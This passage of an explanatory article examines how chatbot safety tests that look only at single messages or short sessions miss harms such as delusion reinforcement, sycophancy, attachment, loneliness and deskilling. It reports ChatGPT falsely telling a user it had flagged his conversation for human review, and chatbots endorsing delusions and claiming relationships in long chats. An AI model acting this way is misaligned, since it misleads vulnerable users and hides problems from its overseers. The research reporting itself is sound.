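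OpenAI acknowledged this problem in May 2026, when it introduced safety summaries to carry such warning signs from one conversation to another. Sometimes, though, the warning sign is in a single message and the model misses it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) gives the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights and cheerfully says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have treated this as play and encouraged it with curious questions.

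Missing facts about the user can also change the result of a safety test. When Kempermann and colleagues gave their grader the profile of a highly vulnerable user, its scores for the same answers fell from about 5 out of 7 to about 3. A company that required a score of 4 before launch, and graded without the profile, could truthfully report that its model had met the safety standard, even though the same answers would fail for highly vulnerable users.

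A model may also give different people different answers. Ibrahim and colleagues criticise tests that assume a single "universal" user, and cite research in which how often models refused dangerous requests depended on who seemed to be asking. Other studies they cite found models more toxic towards African American English than towards Standard American English. Researchers who wrote all their prompts in their own style of English would not find either problem.

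Giving the check more of the user's history helps, but Morrin warns that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes the ones who say least, while a patient whose speech is disorganised may be no danger to anyone. A company that scanned every conversation for alarming language would therefore miss some people in serious trouble and flag others who were safe. Morrin recommends asking people directly how certain they feel about their belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, and how they slept.

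### Rule-breaking content and bad experiences

Social media companies faced this difference between text and experience before chatbot companies did. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes *prevalence*, the estimated share of views that went to content breaking its rules. For bullying and harassment on Instagram in the third quarter of 2021, prevalence was 0.05% to 0.06%, or five to six views in every 10,000.

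That year Meta also surveyed Instagram users about their bad experiences. About 28% said they had seen bullying on Instagram in the previous seven days, and about 8% said they had been bullied themselves. The figures became public after a group of US states sued Meta in 2023.

Part of this huge gap comes from counting different things. Prevalence is a share of views, while the survey gives a share of people, and each person views many posts. At a prevalence of 0.055%, someone who sees 600 posts in a week has a

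$$1-(1-0.00055)^{600} \approx 28\%$$

chance of seeing at least one that breaks the bullying rules. The number 600 is invented, and bullying isn't spread evenly across users, but the calculation shows that both figures could be correct. A company that publishes only the share of views still gives the public a misleading idea of how many people encounter the problem.

The two figures are also based on different definitions of harm. If a girl's classmates have spent the week mocking her clothes, their comment "love the outfit" under her photo is an insult. A moderator who doesn't know about the mockery will see a compliment that breaks no rule, so it won't count towards prevalence, but the girl may well report it in a survey. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the company should measure harm by what users experience. Surveys are imperfect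 too, because people disagree about what counts as bullying and don't always remember when it happened. They also miss harm that people haven't noticed, so Ruth would have reported no bad experiences with her chatbot in her second month.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

A chatbot's behaviour can also change within a conversation. In the August 2025 statement, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training might degrade in long ones. For instance, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. Microsoft had a related problem in 2023. Its Bing chatbot strayed from its intended tone in long conversations, so Microsoft temporarily limited their length.

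One likely reason is that a chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation. After several hundred messages, that includes many replies in which it agreed with the user, and the next reply tends to do the same. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude, told reporters covering Brooks's case that chatbots in long conversations can struggle to recognise that they have drifted into absurdity.

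Developers have begun to test for this. Morrin describes a graph that OpenAI published in October 2025 from a test of conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies as the conversations got longer, while the October version was more stable.

The most detailed evidence comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions or other psychological harm while using chatbots, and selected 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long. At each user message, they gave a newer model the real conversation up to that point and asked it to reply. Another model then graded the reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings for the user.

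| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Claims of a relationship with the user | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | About 21% |
| Help with harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | Under 1% |

The middle column matters because GPT-4o had written most of the original replies. Its scores fell sharply when it answered the same messages again, because the researchers had deliberately picked stretches where the original replies were bad. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the original replies therefore exaggerates the progress. Comparing it with the GPT-4o rerun is fairer and still shows a large improvement. But newer models weren't always better. Claims of a relationship were about twice as common with Claude Opus 4.7 (27.0%) as with the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.6%).

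When Moore and colleagues then included 350 more messages from the earlier conversation, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. They also accounted for the possibility that a model might imitate bad replies from earlier in the conversation. Every 100 extra messages still raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and claims of a relationship by about 6, and made the chatbot about 4 points less likely to discourage harm. Sycophancy and help with harm did not clearly change.

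The exact rates are uncertain because the automated grader matched human judgements only 78% of the time. The researchers published the short conversations but withheld the longer ones because they could not reliably anonymise them. A developer who runs only the public test will not learn how its model behaves after several hundred messages.

Chatbots don't always become less safe as a conversation goes on. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes an April 2026 study in which Luke Nicholls and colleagues played "Lee", a fictional man who believes that reality is a computer simulation, for up to 116 turns. GPT-4o told Lee at the start that it had no emotions or consciousness, but by the end it was calling itself an emergent mind. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro also scored badly, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 grew more cautious as the conversation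 went on. *SimAI* (2026), which used 42 simulated users, also found GPT-4o the riskiest and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest of three models.

Differences between the tests may explain why GPT-5.2 became more careful as the conversation grew longer, while the later GPT-5.4 produced more delusional content. Lee was one invented man with one central delusion, whereas the transcripts came from 18 real people. GPT-5.4 was also continuing conversations that an older model had already led astray, and it might never have let them get that far on its own. The same thing can happen to users when a company replaces the model mid-conversation.

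A test that stops early can even lead to the opposite of the right conclusion. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared pairs of conversations in which the user became steadily more distressed, one with a delusion and one without. The delusion raised the odds that the models would intervene by 62% while the distress was mild, but made them less likely to intervene in the most dangerous phase. The drop was severe in some smaller open models, and the choice of model mattered more than any other factor. Testers who looked only at the opening messages would have concluded that delusions made these models more careful.

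OpenAI has since reported progress on risks that emerge across several conversations. In its May 2026 tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. But OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. The safe response rate could have risen from about 30% to 42%, which would leave most replies unsafe, or from about 70% to 97%.

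### Grading only the end of a conversation

Morrin argues that many mental health tests for chatbots are badly designed because they grade only the final reply. The article compares this to an alcohol programme that helps only people who already have jaundice, a late sign of liver damage. Even tests with several turns often stop after five, but harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

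Some newer tests follow the whole conversation. One of them, Psychosis-bench, has 12 turns in four phases. It scores whether the chatbot brings the user back to reality (0), goes along with a delusion (1) or amplifies it (2). Invented scores for two chatbots show what an end-point grade leaves out:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chatbot B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

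Both chatbots get a perfect score at the end. But chatbot B strengthened the delusion for most of the conversation and pulled back only when the danger became obvious. By then, the user may no longer have been willing to listen.

Grading how a conversation ends can also encourage developers to make the chatbot refuse and stop talking, which looks safe in a transcript. Morrin notes that psychotherapy patients tend to do worse when treatment ends too soon, and that unplanned disconnections can interrupt help from a crisis line. The same may not be true of chatbots, but developers can't find out from a test that gives full marks for a refusal.

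The article therefore proposes reporting how each conversation develops, including how many turns pass before the first sign of risk. It also recommends checking short tests against much longer conversations. Medical schools already assess trainee doctors in a similar way, on a whole interview with an actor instead of on one sentence. The argument is reasonable, but the article doesn't test whether such scores predict harm to real people better than end-point scores do. Morrin suggests finding out by asking patients to donate their transcripts and linking these to their health records.

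### Dangers that a single message reveals

Checks on single messages are still useful. An image of child sexual abuse is harmful whoever sends it and whatever came before it, so a check on that one image can identify it. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that examine text, images and audio in real time, and blocklists that help detect known abuse material. The company released a new tool for finding such material in November 2026, according to its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

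The same approach works for self-harm instructions, which OpenAI's systems block automatically when a classifier recognises them. The classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and in August 2025 OpenAI said it was adjusting their thresholds. Checking each message is fast enough to stop a dangerous answer before anyone reads it, whereas a pattern that takes ten weeks to appear can't trigger an alarm in the first week.

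Moore and colleagues' results also suggest that developers have made the most progress on acute dangers. GPT-5.4 almost never helped with harm, and longer conversations did not detectably change that. But it still reinforced delusions in about one in six replies, and did so more often as conversations grew longer. Morrin considers end-point checks essential for acute hazards and wants to add other measurements.

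### Warnings that nobody acted on

Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, studied Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, with Brooks's permission. They ran to more than a million words. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reports that the chatbot's messages were repeatedly flagged by safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and released publicly earlier in 2025. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, reports that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness.

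The percentages come from a sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. They would mean more if Adler had run the same classifiers on ordinary conversations, since a chatbot that helps someone plan a holiday may also agree with almost everything. Still, the analysis shows that a company can find a pattern by adding up the results of checks on single messages. Agreement in nearly every reply to a man who thinks he is saving the world is a good reason for someone to review the conversation, even though one agreeable reply means little.

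It is unclear whether OpenAI was running these classifiers on live conversations in May 2025, so Adler's results don't prove that it ignored their warnings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. Researchers who had studied heavy users with MIT had also suggested that ChatGPT should prompt people to take a break during very long sessions. Some employees thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company set the idea aside for months, until after reports of serious harm.

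When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" and later said it had submitted several critical flags for human review. These claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not trigger a human review or see flags raised by other systems. A user who believes such a promise may not report the problem anywhere else, and the company would then not hear about a problem that its automated checks had missed.

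Brooks was sceptical and wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. He described severe psychological effects and offered the full transcripts. In the first personal reply, support staff explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He wrote back that this was a serious report of psychological harm and asked for the safety or legal team. Support staff then sent general advice about the chatbot's mistakes and suggested that he give bad answers a thumbs-down. He sent more details, including files of excerpts, and again saw no sign that anyone had read them. Adler has some sympathy for the support staff, who receive an enormous number of messages and often have no training in dealing with people in crisis.

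The human review process OpenAI described that August was for users who planned to harm others, and Brooks had threatened nobody. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks is suing the company.

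## What do studies that follow users for weeks or months find?

Classifiers can show that a chatbot agreed with someone hundreds of times, but researchers have to follow that person to learn whether their life got better or worse. Several teams have followed chatbot users for weeks or months, asking them repeatedly about loneliness, mood, friendships and skills. They found small average effects, mostly on how people relate to the chatbot and to each other. Few of the studies found any change in general wellbeing.

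Researchers often express such effects in *standard deviations*, a measure of how much people differ from one another. If one group scores 0.2 standard deviations higher than another on average, a random member of the first group outscores a random member of the second about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there is no difference. Nobody would notice an effect this small in one friend, but it can matter across hundreds of millions of users.

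### Relief after a conversation

The most encouraging results come from short experiments. De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people talk to a companion chatbot every day for a week and rate their loneliness before and after each conversation. Ratings averaged about 37 points beforehand and fell by an estimated 7.6 points. The drop tended to shrink as the week went on. Loneliness also declined over the week in a control group that never used the chatbot, perhaps because the daily questions made people feel that somebody cared.

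Ben Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes another experiment from the same research. People spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the first two groups and didn't fall in the other two. In a third experiment, talking to GPT-4 relieved loneliness more than writing in a journal.

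We have little reason to doubt this relief, but most of these ratings came within minutes of a conversation, when a benefit should be largest. Ruth would have reported the same relief every evening while she was giving up choir. The relief could build up over months, fade, or come with a loss elsewhere, and a test that ends after one conversation can't distinguish these possibilities.

### From the first session to the twentieth

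In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of repeated use. They made five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had their own experiences and showed an interest in building a relationship with the user. To control the warmth precisely, the researchers used a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity as it wrote.

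The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed personal and emotional topics or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

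The table compares the warm, relationship-seeking versions with the cold ones. The first row compares the first and twentieth sessions of the four-week trial, and the other two rows compare that trial with the single-conversation trial.

| Effect of the warm versions, in points out of 100 | One conversation | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found the model | +11 | +4 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +1.3 (not significant) | +5.8 |
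| Belief that AI is conscious | +0.9 (not significant) | +4.9 |

A one-session test would have favoured the warm versions, because people found them much more engaging and felt better after using them, but it would have missed the growth in attachment. Each week, the researchers asked people how sad they felt when their conversations ended. This sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It increased over the month, mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model.

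Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between wanting and liking, because people can keep wanting an experience they enjoy less and less. In the trial, 23% of participants became sadder about parting from the model while liking it less. The warm versions produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them instead of the cold ones, and one for every 11 among people who also discussed emotional topics. These cases are trends in questionnaire answers over a month, so they may be an early sign of dependence but are far from a diagnosis of addiction.

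Four weeks with the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, as measured by standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional group did about as well as people who had had only one conversation, while the politics group did better. Daily talk about feelings may therefore have deprived people of a small benefit rather than harmed them. The comparison with people who had only one conversation is weaker evidence than the others, because the researchers did not randomly assign people between trials.

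Very warm models were less popular than moderately warm ones, and attachment and engagement peaked at about half the maximum setting. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale, the typical 2025 model came fairly close to that peak, so a company doesn't have to build an extreme companion to get these effects.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a similar trial of flattery. They recruited 1,364 American adults to match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. Over three weeks, most had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version. A control group used no AI for the study.

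After three weeks, people using the sycophantic version of the chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those using the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They were also closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for personal advice. They spent as much time with other people as before, but the flattery seems to have changed how they felt about it.

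These results call for some caution. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, and they found no clear effect on three of their four main outcomes, which were how well people felt others understood them, how open they were to being wrong, and how favourably they compared themselves with others. The topics also involved questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where flattery is most likely to do damage. Three weeks of everyday requests, such as recipes and travel tips, would probably have less effect.

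A company would have seen the benefits of sycophancy first. In the same team's one-session experiments, people rated the sycophantic version 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making them feel validated. In the final experiment, 54.6% of people who tried all three versions wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. The immediate benefit was about three times as large as the later loss of satisfaction, so a company would need far fewer people to detect the benefit than the loss.

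A one-session test could still have picked up a hint of the problem. People who had just talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort (0.18 standard deviations) to make a friend or relative understand them, but product teams rarely ask about this.

The later effects were no stronger in people with weak social ties or in those who already trusted AI. If that holds more widely, protecting a small vulnerable group would not prevent this kind of harm. It looks more like the small risks to many people that Geoffrey Rose described.

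### Does heavy use cause loneliness?

Heavy chatbot users are often lonelier than light users, but lonely people may simply use chatbots more, so it is premature to blame the chatbot, as headlines tend to do. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 1,000 users are lonely and that the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Half of the lonely users become heavy users because they have more empty evenings, while only a tenth of the others do. The heavy users would still be lonelier on average than the light users.

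| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Light users | 100 | 720 | 12% |

Heavy users are more than four times as likely to be lonely, although the chatbot made nobody lonelier. Even if it cured the loneliness of 20 heavy users, 44% of heavy users would remain lonely, and the chatbot would still look harmful.

The best-known study of heavy use was a randomised trial, but it still has part of this problem. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

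People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, depended more on the chatbot and used it more compulsively. These differences remained after adjusting for people's scores at the start, but they were small. Participants also chose how long to talk, so a breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone both talk more and feel lonelier. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under half an hour, so the trial can't show much about people who talk to a chatbot all evening.

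Across all participants, loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time with other people. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, and they note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The randomized comparisons are less alarming. At equal amounts of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But people with the expressive voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people who typed, so comparing them at equal amounts of use leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping them talking. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so the results leave out any dependence that developed during that week.

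Linking heavy daily use to loneliness required observing people for more than one day, so a one-session test would have missed it. Such a test could still have found that people talk longer to an expressive voice, which many product teams would welcome.

OpenAI studied real use at about the same time. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, collected 4,076 survey responses and tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. They compared these heavy users, who had each been among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day, with a random sample of voice users.

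The two groups gave similar survey answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to see ChatGPT as a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. Their conversations differed more, with a small number of people accounting for a large share of the emotional ones. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* warns that averages across the platform may hide effects on this small group. A reviewer who read one random session would most likely have found no emotional content.

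The survey was voluntary, and because people answered it only once, it can't show whether the friendship with ChatGPT or the loneliness came first. Asking the same people several times helps establish the order. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that at each point, 26% to 30% had recently used a chatbot for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

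People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their social use also tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. These results suggest that loneliness and social use of chatbots reinforce each other.

The evidence that loneliness predicts later chatbot use is stronger than the evidence that chatbot use predicts later loneliness. Folk and Dunn found both links when they measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, they again found that disconnected people turned to chatbots later, but they found no clear sign that chatbot use reduced connection. They call their analysis exploratory and ask readers not to draw strong conclusions from it.

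*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied people more likely to form attachments. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used the service intensively at the start generally still did a year later, and those still heavily involved had lower wellbeing. Early use was only very weakly linked to lower wellbeing through continued use (0.03 standard deviations). Less time with other people in person explained most of the link between continued use and wellbeing.

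This is close to what happened to Ruth. But the second survey measured continued use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. A user whose friends had moved away would fit the pattern equally well. Early use did not predict wellbeing a year later once the researchers accounted for continued use.

### Two weeks without AI

If heavy and light users differ in too many ways to compare, researchers can take AI away from some existing users at random. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI assistants for 14 days in one group and one day in the other.

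About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mainly to get things done rather than for company, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group. The two-week group also met others in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported. Their mood, general wellbeing and working hours did not clearly change.

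The participants' comments suggest an explanation. About 8% said they had asked other people for help they would normally have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues. Such requests are trivial, but they give people a reason to talk. Ruth first asked her chatbot for recipes for one, and she could have asked her sister instead.

Effects in this trial also took time to develop. The gap between the groups in time spent socialising widened over the two weeks, so a shorter ban would have shown a smaller gap. Two weeks after the ban ended, the groups differed in loneliness by 0.16 standard deviations, and people in the 14-day group also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives. Neither difference had been clear on the last day of the ban. This follow-up works much like the post-periods that Google used to study adverts,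 though some of the effect may come from people using less AI after the ban. They said they used less, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no clear difference.

The trial has several weaknesses:

- Everyone knew whether they had given up AI for a day or two weeks, and people who expect a break to make them more sociable may report that it did.
- The researchers only accepted people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depended on it most.
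- By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out but only 14% of the two-week group, which stood to earn a much larger bonus. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for this.
- They had planned the study to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations. When a study finds an effect much smaller than it was built to detect, the estimate is imprecise and is more likely to be too large than too small.

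Despite these problems, this is the most direct evidence so far that ordinary AI use can crowd out human contact. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, but time spent with AI each day did not predict who benefited. That makes sense if the harm comes from habits that form over months, such as no longer asking colleagues for help, rather than from the time spent chatting each day.

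### Skills with and without the tool

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) also found that the amount of use explained little. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with records of their use (described in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*). Life satisfaction, self-knowledge and relationships held steady. Only people's sense of their own capability changed clearly, falling from 4.21 to 4.12.

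*有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, found no clear link between wellbeing and hours of use, active days or number of conversations. Wellbeing was higher among people who said they used AI deliberately and could control their use. Deliberate use correlated most strongly with self-knowledge, at 0.36, so it accounts for about 13% of the differences between people on that measure ($0.36^2 \approx 0.13$). The direction of causation is again unclear, since someone who feels in control of life in general will probably say the same about their use of AI.

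Young people reported the biggest losses. A quarter of those aged 18 to 24 said that AI had worn away one of their skills, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. 虎嗅网 reports that young people's sense of capability fell by 0.27, three times the average. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) instead gives the 0.27 fall for a single question about whether people were building new skills and knowledge.

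Claude may not be the cause. People whose use increased over the six months felt slightly more capable. The survey had no comparison group of people who didn't use AI, and young people could have lost confidence for other reasons, such as a bad job market. The survey also measured how capable people felt, which can differ from how capable they are. Someone who sees an AI do their job well may lose confidence without losing skill, while the students in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues learned less than they thought.

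A better approach is to test what people can do without the tool. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) did this with doctors at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, but doctors still carried out some examinations without it. The study compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after, 1,443 in total.

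Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. If the drop reflects a loss of skill, about one patient in 17 left with an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found. A one-day test of the system would have measured doctors' performance with it switched on, and randomised trials had generally found that such systems raise detection.

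The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed too. But the researchers measured actual performance in experienced doctors, and the change appeared within months. A loss like this matters most if the system fails, or if a doctor moves to a hospital that doesn't have it.

In software development, problems can build up in the code itself. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that had not. In the first month after adoption, the projects using Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as before. After two months, this gain had disappeared. Warnings from automatic quality checks rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 41%, and both stayed high.

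The researchers' analysis suggests that the extra complexity was one reason the projects slowed down again. An experiment that timed programmers on one task, or even a one-month trial, would have made Cursor look like a great success. Teams chose whether to adopt Cursor, and those planning a burst of work may have been more likely to do so. Coding tools have improved a lot since then. They may now write cleaner code or just add complicated code faster, and finding out which would again take several months.

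### The people who stop answering

Long studies depend on people who keep answering, and the longest ones lost most of their participants:

| Study | Length | People at the start | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 2,028 | 89% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 1,364 | 84% of those given a chatbot |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | 625 | 80% |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | 2,149 | 46% answered all four surveys |
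| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | 1,182 | 37% |
| Anthropic | 6 months | 2,192 | 28% |

Losing this many people can change a result even if those who leave differ only slightly from those who stay. In the survey of Claude users, the sense of capability fell by an average of 0.09 among the 624 people who answered twice. If it had risen by an average of just 0.036 among the other 1,568, the overall change would have been zero. If theirs fell by more than 0.09 on average, the survey understated the decline. The second survey can't show which is closer to the truth because these people didn't answer it.

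Dropout could hide harm if people in a crisis stop answering, or exaggerate it if people who have made new friends do. The trials kept more of their participants, partly because they paid people and lasted only a few weeks. They can best show whether AI use causes harm, but they end before many slow harms would appear.

Taking part in a study can also change people, as the control group in the week-long companion experiment suggests. Including a comparison group that answers the same questions removes much of this effect from the results, but the surveys of Claude and Character.AI users had no such group.

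### What would people have done otherwise?

Some of these results seem to conflict. Chatbots relieved loneliness in the short experiments, but giving them up relieved loneliness among ChatGPT users. Tappin argues that a chatbot's effect depends on what the person would have done instead, which could explain the difference. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot may be better than 15 minutes alone with one's thoughts, about as good as talking to a stranger, and worse than an evening with friends, a comparison the short experiments didn't include.

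The studies in this section compared chatbots with quite different things:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A chatbot against YouTube or sitting alone, for 15 minutes | Less loneliness with the chatbot |
| A warm chatbot against a cold one, for four weeks | More attachment, no clear effect on emotional or social health |
| A flattering chatbot against a neutral one, for three weeks | Slightly less satisfaction with other people |
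| Two weeks without AI against one day without it | Slightly less loneliness without AI |

All four results can be true at once. A chatbot might comfort someone who is alone this evening and also make them slightly more likely to be alone next month.

The same issue affects research on therapy. Tappin describes a four-week trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts adapted for mental health treatment. Symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders fell more among people who used Therabot than among people on a waiting list. Critics replied that being on a waiting list can make people feel worse. Therabot might have looked less effective if compared with a human therapist, but the waiting list may be the realistic alternative for someone who would otherwise wait months for an appointment.

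Tappin makes a similar objection to the work of Cheng and colleagues, who compared chatbots with anonymous strangers on Reddit and with an AI instructed to disapprove of the user. Most people with a personal problem would ask a partner or friend, who might take their side even more readily than a sycophantic chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues partly answer this by using a neutral chatbot, but their main comparison is still between two AIs.

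The objection is strong when the question is whether chatbots are good or bad for people overall, but much weaker when a developer is deciding about a particular version. When OpenAI chooses between a flattering model and a neutral one, its users will talk to one or the other, so the right comparison is between the two. If the flattering model leaves people less satisfied with their friends, that harm counts against it even if their friends flatter them too.

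To answer the broader question, researchers need to know what chatbot use replaces. Tappin suggests diaries, repeated surveys and experiments in which people give up the technology, as in the study by Zhao and colleagues. He also points out that the alternatives change as more people adopt AI, because the friend you would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot. In that case, giving up AI for two weeks while everyone else keeps using it won't bring back the social life people had before.

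One person's alternatives can also change. If Ruth joined a trial now, the researchers would compare evenings with the chatbot to evenings alone, and would probably conclude that the chatbot is good for her.

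## Can a product be tested and monitored across a user's whole history?

Researchers who recruit Ruth after she has given up choir have already missed the change they want to measure. To observe that change, a company would have to test before release how its model behaves with a person over many months, or follow real users from their first conversation. Developers and researchers have built parts of both, but these don't yet cover a person's whole history, and the designs that follow someone most closely tend to require the most private information.

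### Simulated users

A developer can't ethically give vulnerable people a faulty model for months to see what happens to them, so many tests use a second language model to play the user. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes Spiral-Bench, a test the AI researcher Sam Paech created in 2025. The open model Kimi K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker" and holds 30 conversations of 20 turns each with the tested model, on subjects such as conspiracy theories and AI consciousness. GPT-5 then grades every reply for behaviours such as pushing back, flattering the user or reinforcing a delusion. The Decoder reports that in the first results, GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 points and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

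The set-up can greatly change such results. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) adapted the test for the ChatGPT website, with research assistants copying each message across by hand. Automated tests normally use the *API*, which connects software directly to a model. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, where it pointed users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less, and in the opposite direction. When the researchers retested the same API connection two months later, the behaviour had completely reversed. An API score may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves in the app, even a few weeks later.

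Test results also depend on which person is simulated. *AI-induced psychosis* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on Spiral-Bench but quite well on the author's own test, which also dealt with symptoms of psychosis.

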